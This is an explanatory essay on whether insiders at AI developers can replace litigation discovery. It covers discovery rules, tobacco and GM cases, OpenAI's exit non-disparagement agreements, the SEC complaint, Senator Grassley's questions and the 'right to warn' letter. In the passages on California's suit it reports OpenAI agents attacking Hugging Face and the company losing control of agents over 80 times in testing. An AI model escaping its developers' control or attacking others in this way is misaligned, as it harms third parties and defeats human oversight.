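# Whistleblowing by AI company insiders as a substitute for litigation discovery

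## What discovery does, and the argument that insiders can replace it

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Much of what the public knows about how companies dealt with dangerous products, such as cigarettes and faulty car parts, came out because injured people sued and courts made the companies open their files. Lawsuits mostly can't do this for developers of advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because the harms that most worry many researchers and governments are catastrophes that have not happened, so there are no injured people to sue over them. What outsiders have learned about how these companies handle safety has come largely from insiders, meaning current and former employees, officers and board members, who decided to talk.

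### How a lawsuit opens a company's files

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, which states what the defendant allegedly did and which law it broke. Defendants usually respond by asking the judge to dismiss the case. In federal court, the complaint survives only if the facts it alleges, taken as true, make the claim plausible. The plaintiff normally has to find those facts without seeing the defendant's documents, so people who suspect that something is wrong inside a company but cannot say what tend to fail at this stage.

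The federal rules, collected in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, generally let discovery begin once the two sides have met to plan it. Each side can then demand documents, and the other has 30 days to respond. Discovery covers anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged, even if it would not be admissible at trial. Each side can also take up to ten depositions without the judge's permission. In a deposition, a witness is questioned under oath before trial, normally for no more than one seven-hour day. The testimony is recorded and can be used in court. Lawyers may object, but the witness usually has to answer anyway. A party can also depose a corporation, which must send people to testify to whatever information it can reasonably obtain.

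Privilege is the main lawful ground for withholding information in discovery. It covers confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice, and a related protection covers material that a party prepared for litigation. A company that withholds a document on this ground must say so and describe the document well enough for the other side to contest the claim.

Discovery does not by itself make the material public. A party may share what it obtains unless a judge issues a protective order, which restricts who may see or publish the material. The rules require "good cause" for such an order, but in practice the two sides often request one together, because a plaintiff's lawyer who agrees to secrecy gets the documents sooner. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 2.2 million federal dockets and estimated that judges grant 95 to 97 per cent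 of these joint requests. It opens with the case of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died when her Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a Georgia highway. Her parents' suit turned up evidence that some people at General Motors had long known of a defective ignition switch. A 2011 protective order stopped the parents from telling anyone, and more motorists died before the company recalled the cars in 2014.

Discovery documents can become public when a lawyer attaches them to a motion, a witness is questioned about them at trial, or a settlement requires the company to publish them. Once a document is part of the court record, the public has a right to see it unless a judge seals it. Sealing is supposed to require a stricter test than a protective order, but Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026) found in *[Sealed Document]* that judges grant at least 90 per cent of motions to seal. One sealed file in Montana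 held evidence that the gunmaker Remington knew its Model 700 rifle could fire by itself. Twelve years after the shooting behind that case, the same model killed a nine-year-old boy in the same state. Whistleblowing by insiders should therefore be compared with discovery as it works in practice, which often informs only the litigants.

### The five things discovery supplies

Discovery lets parties compel disclosure, search broadly, obtain authenticated records made at the time of the events, take sworn testimony, and cross-examine witnesses. A substitute could provide some of these abilities without the rest.

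Discovery is compulsory, so the company's consent does not matter. If the company defies a discovery order, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proved, strike its defence or enter judgment against it. If it fails to preserve electronic records because it intends to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were damaging. Discovery is also broad, because the requesting side describes categories of documents and the company must turn over what fits them, flattering or not, including documents that no single employee ever saw together.

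Records made at the time matter because people remember selectively, especially once they know how things ended. An email from the week of a decision shows what its author was willing to write before anyone had a reason to revise the story. Discovery rules also help settle whether the email is real. One side can ask the other to admit that a document is genuine, and 30 days of silence counts as an admission. A party that refuses without good reason may have to pay what it cost the other side to prove it.

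A witness who lies under oath can be prosecuted for perjury. Cross-examination can also reveal honest mistakes, because the opposing lawyer asks what the witness saw personally and what they heard from others, and shows them documents that contradict their account.

The Minnesota tobacco case used all of this. The state and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the cigarette companies in 1994, forty years after the first such suit. Walburn (1999), one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes the case in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*. Suits from the 1950s through the 1970s had produced virtually no internal documents. Minnesota's lawyers got about 35 million pages in four years, after more than a dozen appeals. Near the end of the trial, they also got about 40,000 documents that the companies had claimed were privileged.

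Among the papers was a 1958 report by three British scientists who had toured the American tobacco firms. They wrote that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. At the trial in 1998, Geoffrey Bible, chief executive of Philip Morris, testified that he did not know whether anybody had died from smoking. The report shows what people across the industry believed, and dates that belief more reliably than later recollections could, though it does not prove what any company's board had concluded. The industry also believed from the 1960s that nicotine was addictive but denied it in public until the early 2000s, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018). Settlements with the states made about 70 million pages public, according to *Open doorway to truth*.

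### Why an injury usually has to come first

Minnesota could point to smokers who were already ill. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have standing. To have it, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury of their own that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a court could remedy. In 1992 the Supreme Court turned away conservationists who had sued under the Endangered Species Act, because the threat of a species' extinction did not by itself injure any of them.

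In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court applied the same thinking to risk. TransUnion, a credit agency, had put misleading alerts in consumers' files. The Court held that 6,332 members of the class could not recover damages for the mere risk that TransUnion might send their files to someone, because there was no proof that it had. A risk of future harm can support an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct, but only if the harm is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

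Suppose a woman believes an AI developer is training a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. She cannot claim damages because the model has not harmed her. To get an injunction, she would have to persuade a judge that the danger is imminent, though specialists disagree about whether it is. The evidence that might settle the question is in the company's files, and she cannot demand those until her case is under way.

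There are ways around this. State courts need not follow the federal rule on standing. Investors can sue over misleading statements and employees over dismissals. Musk v. Altman brought out evidence about safety, although the dispute was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. A state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without having suffered a personal injury. For example, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. But even that suit came after an event in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

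### Whistleblowers, leakers, critics and witnesses

When nobody can sue, information held inside an AI company has to come out by some means other than discovery. The insiders who have it differ in their legal position and in what information they can provide.

A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. The OpenAI insiders who complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024 about the company's staff agreements were whistleblowers in this sense. A leaker passes confidential material, often anonymously, to someone who has no power over the company, typically a journalist or a researcher. In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, received a package of internal tobacco papers from an unnamed sender. MPR News' *STANTON GLANTZ...anti-tobacco researcher from University of California-San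 Francisco* (1998) called the book he drew from them a "keyhole glimpse" of the industry, compared with a Minnesota trial that "knocked down the door". The leak, about 4,000 pages, was still useful. *The move to open* recounts how the University of California beat the industry's lawsuit over the papers, which litigators later used against the companies.

Some people resign and criticise their old employer in public. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote on social media that safety had taken a back seat to products. He released no documents with this criticism. A witness under subpoena, by contrast, is legally required to attend, but can still refuse to give answers that might be incriminating. Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, invoked this Fifth Amendment right when lawyers in the Minnesota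 case questioned him about a handwritten note on sending documents to Germany and destroying others.

The same person can take on several of these roles in turn, and the law treats them differently. Employers may not legally punish someone for making a protected disclosure, but a report usually has to go to particular recipients to qualify as one. A letter to a regulator may qualify where a public post with the same words would not.

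### The substitution argument

Parts of the case for relying on insiders appear in several works on AI policy. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends more attention to whistleblowing because trade secrecy and other intellectual property rights keep crucial information out of reach, and because whistleblowers have been effective where a company knows far more than its overseers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, count whistleblower protection among the key instruments of transparency. Neither work claims that insiders can replace discovery outright. That claim needs five premises:

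1. Discovery needs a lawsuit.
2. A catastrophic risk that has not materialised rarely supports one.
3. Insiders hold the relevant knowledge.
4. Enough of them can speak, and will.
5. Outsiders can trust what they say, and check it.

There is less need for a substitute for discovery if lawsuits or something like them turn out to be available. Insiders do not meet whatever need remains if they don't know the relevant facts, stay silent or are unreliable.

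**Discovery needs a lawsuit.** This is true, but it would not matter if someone could compel the same evidence without suing. The federal rules do allow a deposition before a case begins. However, the petitioner must expect to be a party to a suit that cannot yet go ahead, and must tell the court what the witness will probably say, so the procedure works for preserving known testimony but poorly for finding new evidence. Regulators and attorneys general can also issue investigative subpoenas. California used them on OpenAI before suing and, according to its complaint, received "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. That account comes from OpenAI's opponent in litigation. California also reports in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more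 than 80 times during testing, so the inquiry did produce some information.

**Unrealised risk rarely supports a suit.** Judges could undermine this premise by accepting expert forecasts as proof of imminent harm, but it is more likely to fail because smaller accidents happen first. The attack on Hugging Face, though not a catastrophe, gave California a case about how OpenAI contains its models. Whether a much larger disaster happens would also depend on containment. If AI systems do limited damage more often, someone will more often have standing to ask for the files.

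**Insiders hold the knowledge.** *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90 per cent were insiders, and at least 90 per cent knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. However, the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, and an employee who knew only a small part of what happened would seldom appear on such a list. Insiders would also lack the necessary knowledge if a company divided its work so that nobody saw the whole, or if nobody inside had noticed the danger. According to the California complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If so, a whistleblower could not have reported the attack before then.

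**The argument assumes that enough insiders can and will speak.** Between 57 and 67 per cent of the people in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent. The sample includes only people who spoke, so it doesn't show how many others kept quiet. Contracts, money or fear could each keep too many insiders from speaking, and so could gaps in legal protection. Many statutes protect only people who report lawbreaking, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, fills some of that gap. How many insiders are enough depends on the question. One person with one memo can establish that a test failed, but a claim about a company's habits needs several people from different teams.

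**Outsiders can trust and check the accounts.** An insider who speaks outside litigation is not under oath or questioned by an opposing lawyer, and outsiders don't see the full file. The insider may distort the story because of a grievance, repeat office rumour or be sincerely mistaken. Outsiders can't check the account if the only records that could confirm or refute it stay with the company, and they can't check a forecast even with those records. The California complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". An internal document could show that they believed this, and perhaps why, but not that they were right. Outsiders can best check accounts that come with documents, but taking documents is what most exposes an insider to a claim for breach of confidence.

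## Agreements that kept departing OpenAI staff silent, and the complaint to the SEC

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. This went beyond the usual duty of confidentiality. The details became public because former employees gave the paperwork to a journalist at Vox.

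### What the exit papers required

OpenAI gives its staff part of their pay as equity, which they earn gradually. Once it has vested, they tend to regard it as pay they have already earned. But because OpenAI was a private company, its equity did not trade on a stock exchange, and staff could sell it only when the company arranged a sale, known as a tender offer.

When someone resigned, OpenAI sent termination papers that included a general release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the company. The release contained a non-disparagement agreement, which is a contract not to criticise a company, even with facts that are already public. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that the agreement bound people for life.

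*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the contract's ban on "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Unlike a defamatory statement, a derogatory one can be true, so on its face the clause covered accurate criticism. Anyone who broke it would owe OpenAI "all damages" the company might incur, with no upper limit.

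Another clause required signers to keep the agreement's terms secret forever. According to Piper, even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. The clause also misled outsiders, who could not tell that former employees' silence meant very little under these terms, and so might reasonably have taken some comfort if dozens of researchers left and none complained.

A separation letter told departing employees with vested equity units that they had to sign the release within 60 days to keep those units. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week and got an email repeating the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity", adding that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox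 that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Most people gave in and signed. One person refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him a second set of papers, in which it instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers if he did not sign. Units are worth little to an owner who can never sell them, but a company that makes this threat can still truthfully say that it has not taken anyone's equity away.

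A court might not have enforced these agreements. Beth Barnes, who headed research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, signed the release when she left OpenAI. In a reply to the *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* post, she wrote that lawyers had since told her the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. One reason for doubt is that a contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people only what they had already earned. OpenAI could have answered that the documents governing its equity had made the units conditional from the start. Nobody tested either argument in court, and a researcher with a week to decide could not count on winning.

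The number of people affected is uncertain. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 might have signed, based on a list of the former staff who could be found rather than a count of signatures. The post traced the non-disparagement term back to at least 2017. The threat to equity came in 2019, according to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, whose work included forecasting how fast AI would advance. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit papers. In a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME's article *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives approximately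 $2 million. Both figures are estimates because the equity had no market price.

Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of what he owned to keep the option of speaking about OpenAI later, though he did not yet know what he wanted to say. Refusing to sign spared him only the additional promises, because the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he was hired continued after he left. If he did eventually warn people of a danger, the benefit would go mostly to strangers while his family would bear the whole cost, and few people can be expected to accept that.

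Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, did sign, about a year earlier, "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", as The Decoder quotes him. Barnes, by contrast, wrote that it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity back, and that she kept to the agreement mainly because she wanted AI companies to trust her with confidential information. The threat of losing equity worked on some people, but others could stay quiet without it because they wanted to seem trustworthy.

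Kokotajlo appears to have kept his equity, since OpenAI promised in May 2024 not to cancel anyone's units, whether or not they had signed. He could not have known that in April. Everyone who signed had promised to hide the agreement, so it could stay secret only if nobody refused. His refusal, perhaps unintentionally, left him free to confirm publicly what it had meant for him. He later helped organise a June 2024 open letter asking AI companies to let their staff warn the public, and he made a disputed claim about tests of GPT-4 in India.

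### What Altman said he knew, and what he had signed

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024. OpenAI then told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told her that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

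The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on social media. He repeated that the company had never clawed back vested equity, but acknowledged that its exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message that also leaked, Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the provision about a month before.

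On 22 May Vox published documents that cast doubt on this account. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president in charge of personnel, had signed the letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign or lose their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. The documents most relevant to Altman's apology were the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023. All three signatures on the signature page were Altman's. Under these papers, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and decide who could sell in a tender offer.

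So Altman had signed his name to the power he said he had not known about. That doesn't prove he lied, because chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and he may not have read the passage or remembered it a year later. He may also have meant by "this" only that he did not know his staff were using the clause to press people into signing. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, Kwon did not answer the question but said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem.

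The leak established who signed which document and when, but not what Altman knew. A lawyer with the power of discovery could have demanded earlier drafts and the emails sent with them, though OpenAI might have withheld some of these as legal advice. She could also have shown Altman the page at a deposition and asked him under oath whether he had read it, who had proposed it, and when he first heard that anyone was relying on it.

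The papers are consistent with Altman's other point. They contain threats to cancel vested equity, but Vox reported no case in which OpenAI had done so. His denial did not cover the threat to shut people out of tender offers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as others and that the company did not expect this to change, but at least one former employee had a written warning to the contrary.

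The leak could not compel anyone to testify, but it brought change quickly. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI announced that it would drop the non-disparagement clause. The evidence about General Motors' ignition switches, by contrast, stayed under a protective order for years.

### How OpenAI released former staff

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any of their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company confirmed it was releasing most of them from those clauses. In a statement quoted by CNBC, OpenAI said it would not release people whose non-disparagement provision was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Mutual terms are more likely in negotiated departures, and senior people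 are better placed to negotiate, so this exception may have covered some of those who knew most.

The emails also differed. Some former employees reported in the replies to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". One who had worked there in 2017 was released only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. The secrecy clause remained in force, and announcing the release would reveal that there had been an agreement, so this person did not feel free to announce it and said nothing publicly until OpenAI's personnel department gave permission. Barnes pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so it was unclear whether an email from OpenAI was enough.

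To get round the secrecy, the post asked every former OpenAI employee who was free to speak to say so, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. Some internet companies used a similar method. They stated on their websites that they had never received a secret government demand for customer data, and would delete the sentence if one came. Only five people had reported being released when the post was published, and it took this as a sign that OpenAI had not written to everyone. This is weak evidence, since most people who receive such an email have no particular reason to announce it.

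Their larger worry was that some former staff now had jobs evaluating AI companies, in government institutes and independent testing organisations. One reader objected that people in those jobs avoid criticising companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan. Another replied that a hidden reason to stay silent matters a great deal on the rare occasions when such a person feels obliged to speak. The reply is stronger, because a regulator who relies on an evaluator's judgement needs to know about any contract that penalises unfavourable judgements.

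### What ordinary confidentiality protects

AI developers have good reasons to make employees keep secrets. Training methods are expensive to develop, and the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it, so a company that let staff talk freely could lose that protection. Leaked details of a company's computer security would help people break in. The most sensitive secret is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so people who believe advanced AI is dangerous have more reason than most to want the weights kept secret.

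A company can protect confidential information without banning criticism. If a former employee wrote that the tests described in a published OpenAI safety report were too short, she would break the non-disparagement agreement. She would not break a non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract not to reveal confidential information, because the report was already public. If she instead published an unreleased test result, she would break the non-disclosure agreement even if the result made the company look good.

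Companies sometimes have a fair reason to ask for a non-disparagement promise, such as ending a bitter dispute, and they commonly pay severance in return. An employee who turns down the money is no worse off than before. But under OpenAI's agreement, employees who refused risked losing compensation they had already earned, and those who signed made a promise that never expired and that they had to keep secret.

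In Barnes's experience, confidentiality agreements did more to hold back criticism of AI companies on safety than the non-disparagement agreements that drew attention, because confidentiality agreements cover anything a person observed on the inside. She also mentioned informal pressures, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for the critic's former colleagues, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. If she is right, the releases of May 2024 did little to make insiders a substitute for discovery, because they restored former staff's right to comment on public facts but left the contents of internal documents and meetings, which discovery would produce, confidential. Barnes wanted companies to clearly protect employees who report safety concerns, even when a report requires disclosing confidential information.

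### Agreements at other AI developers

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had also used non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged in mid-2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had begun removing them, and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had left it unclear whether signers could disclose them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2022, confirmed that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement he was not supposed to reveal.

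Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's because nobody stood to lose equity, but in both cases outsiders could not tell which former employees were free to speak. A current Anthropic employee found no clause requiring silence in their own contract. This was little help, because OpenAI introduced its clause only when employees left, so its current staff would have found nothing in their contracts either.

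There is less evidence about other companies. One former OpenAI employee, replying to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, said they had never been under a non-disparagement agreement with anyone and had only a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, Google's parent company. A single contract is weak evidence about a company of that size. California's SB 53 has since banned contracts that stop certain employees of frontier developers from reporting catastrophic risks.

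### How a securities rule reaches a private AI company

In 2024 one or more OpenAI insiders complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the sale of shares and other investments. The SEC has a rule against contracts that discourage people from talking to it, although it has no particular responsibility for AI safety.

Congress set up the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. People whose information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. The SEC added Rule 21F-17 the following year. Its central provision, in the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids "any action to impede" people from contacting the agency's staff directly about a suspected breach of securities law.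 This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for certain information about the legal representation of a client.

The rule applies to any "person", which in law includes a company, whether or not its shares trade on an exchange. This makes some sense, because private companies also sell securities to investors and grant them to staff, and can defraud both. Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, paid $225,000 over its separation agreements in a case the SEC (2023) brought under the rule.

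Lawyers have questioned how far the SEC's rule reaches. Bishop points out in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that its wording could seemingly apply to anyone. A company could argue that Congress created a programme to reward whistleblowers and protect them from retaliation, but never gave the SEC power over the employment contracts of every business in the country. That argument is somewhat more promising now than when the SEC wrote the rule, because federal judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes after a Supreme Court decision in June 2024.

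The rule also covers only conversations with SEC staff about possible breaches of securities law. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous can use it only if the danger also matters to investors, for example because the company told them it had tested the model properly when it hadn't. The rule would not protect her if she took the same facts to a newspaper.

### The letter of July 2024

The lawyer Stephen Kohn wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024 on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers (quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). His letter followed a formal complaint with OpenAI's agreements attached. The Washington Post obtained the letter and the complaint from a source in Congress and reported on them that month. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers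 File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations. The SEC had settled cases over similar terms before.

The letter alleged that employees needed OpenAI's permission before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Such a term is a serious obstacle because an employee who asks permission alerts the company to the report and can no longer make it anonymously. The SEC's first case under Rule 21F-17, in 2015, concerned a similar requirement at the engineering company KBR, which paid $130,000, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*. The firm represented the whistleblower in that case and represents those at OpenAI. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not approach the agency themselves, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower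 Protection Rule* (2024).

**Waived rewards.** The letter also alleged that employees had to give up the payments that Congress created for whistleblowers. The closest precedents for this term are Monolith's case and seven settlements that the SEC announced on the same day in September 2024, with combined penalties of more than $3 million, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* (2024). OpenAI was not one of the seven. The SEC reasons that a report can end a career, and that people are less likely to take the risk if they have signed away the compensation.

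OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses allegedly made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a confidential report to a regulator is not obviously a statement "calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". But the clause covered statements to "any third party", and an employee without a lawyer might well assume that this included a government agency.

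Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the whistleblowers said the agreements were themselves evidence of a violation. J.P. Morgan's clients had similarly promised to keep their settlements and the underlying facts confidential.

The extracts on LessWrong confirm the wording of the non-disparagement and secrecy terms. For the other two allegations, the public depends largely on the lawyer's description of the agreements that he sent to the SEC.

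Kohn's firm also argued that the agreements might violate two other laws. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret when confidentially reporting a suspected violation of the law to the government. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence.

The letter asked the SEC to make companies stop using such agreements and tell all current and former employees that the agreements were void. It also requested fines even where a company had already corrected its contracts, action against any company that had enforced the agreements or retaliated, and rewards for the people who reported them. The request for rewards gave the whistleblowers a financial interest in the outcome, which is a reason to read the lawyer's characterisations with some care, though it doesn't change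 what the contracts said.

OpenAI told the press that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The response did not address the past agreements that, according to the letter, required consent and waived rewards.

### Senator Grassley's questions

Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, obtained a copy of the letter. His staff spoke to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and requested records. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman and asked for answers by 15 August to three questions:

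1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, what did each concern, and did OpenAI allow it?
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, on what basis, and with what outcome?

The second question was the most probing because the answer would have shown how the alleged consent requirement worked in practice. But an answer of zero would have been hard to interpret, since it could have meant either that nobody had anything to report or that everyone who did was afraid to ask for consent.

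OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. On the day of the letter, Altman wrote on social media that in May the company had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity. His post addressed only part of the first question and neither of the others. Grassley could not compel an answer because, as the senior minority member of the Senate Budget Committee, he could not issue a subpoena on his own authority. A litigant whose opponent ignored the same questions could have asked a judge to order a response.

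### No public outcome at the SEC

By early December 2026, more than two years after the letter, no SEC action against OpenAI over these agreements had become public. The SEC was still enforcing the rule in May 2026, when it settled with the shoe retailer Foot Locker. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) describes this as the first such settlement since January 2025. According to the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026), about 148 departing employees had signed away their right to whistleblower awards to receive severance.

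Outsiders cannot tell whether the SEC dropped the OpenAI complaint, is still investigating, or never began, because the agency does not normally announce when it opens an investigation or closes one without action. The delay alone is little evidence either way, since Foot Locker had removed the offending term from its templates by June 2024 and its settlement came almost two years later.

The Foot Locker case would help the SEC if it did act against OpenAI. Foot Locker paid $148,000 even though it had begun to fix its contracts before the agency contacted it, and the SEC did not need to show that the waiver had deterred anyone, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). The similar Monolith case involved 22 agreements, with no evidence that the company had enforced the term or kept anyone from contacting the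 SEC, according to the law firm Wiley's *Think Because You Are a Private Company the SEC Is Not Your Problem? Think Again*. Under those precedents, OpenAI could not avoid liability by showing that it had never taken anyone's equity and had changed its paperwork in May 2024.

But all of these precedents are settlements. Regulatory Oversight notes that no court has yet decided whether such language impedes whistleblowers. A company facing a modest fine has little reason to spend more than that on lawyers to challenge the SEC's reading of its own rule.

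The fines are modest. Foot Locker's came to $1,000 per agreement and Monolith's to about $10,000. The SEC does not set penalties per agreement, but at those rates a fine covering the 500 people who may have signed with OpenAI would be between $500,000 and about $5 million. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time, and a single researcher stood to lose nearly $2 million by refusing to sign.

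## The 2024 "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff warn outsiders about dangerous technology even when nobody has broken a law. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity.

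### The argument

The signatories said that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, so the signatories did not trust all of them to volunteer it. They concluded that until governments supervise the companies effectively, current and former employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable".

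Confidentiality agreements let the employees raise concerns only with the companies that might be causing the problem. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories, from deeper inequality to human extinction, were not yet regulated. Some signatories also feared retaliation.

The letter contains much of the case for relying on insiders instead of discovery, but the signatories' claim was narrower. It holds only while government oversight is ineffective, so a regulator with the power to demand test results would weaken it. Even if employees know things the public ought to know, it doesn't follow that each employee should decide what to publish. Most of the dispute over the letter was about whether they should.

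### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that bans "disparagement" or criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
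3. The company will support "a culture of open criticism". Current and former employees may raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, as well as with the board, regulators or an independent organisation, if they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against current or former employees who make risk-related confidential information public "after other processes have failed".

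The fourth principle came with conditions. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Until then, employees should stay free to go to the public. An employee could therefore publish confidential information if the company has no adequate process or if its process has failed. The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed.

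### Who signed, and what the anonymity shows

Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all former employees, signed by name, while four current and two former employees signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Three prominent AI researchers from outside the companies, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

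Every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously. This suggests that they expected some harm from being identified, but not that OpenAI would have punished them. They may have worried more about colleagues or reporters than managers. Kokotajlo, who had already left, was "a bit scared of media attention", according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Outsiders also can't tell what the six anonymous signers knew, because the list wouldn't distinguish a researcher who had seen alarming test results from a salesperson who had read about them.

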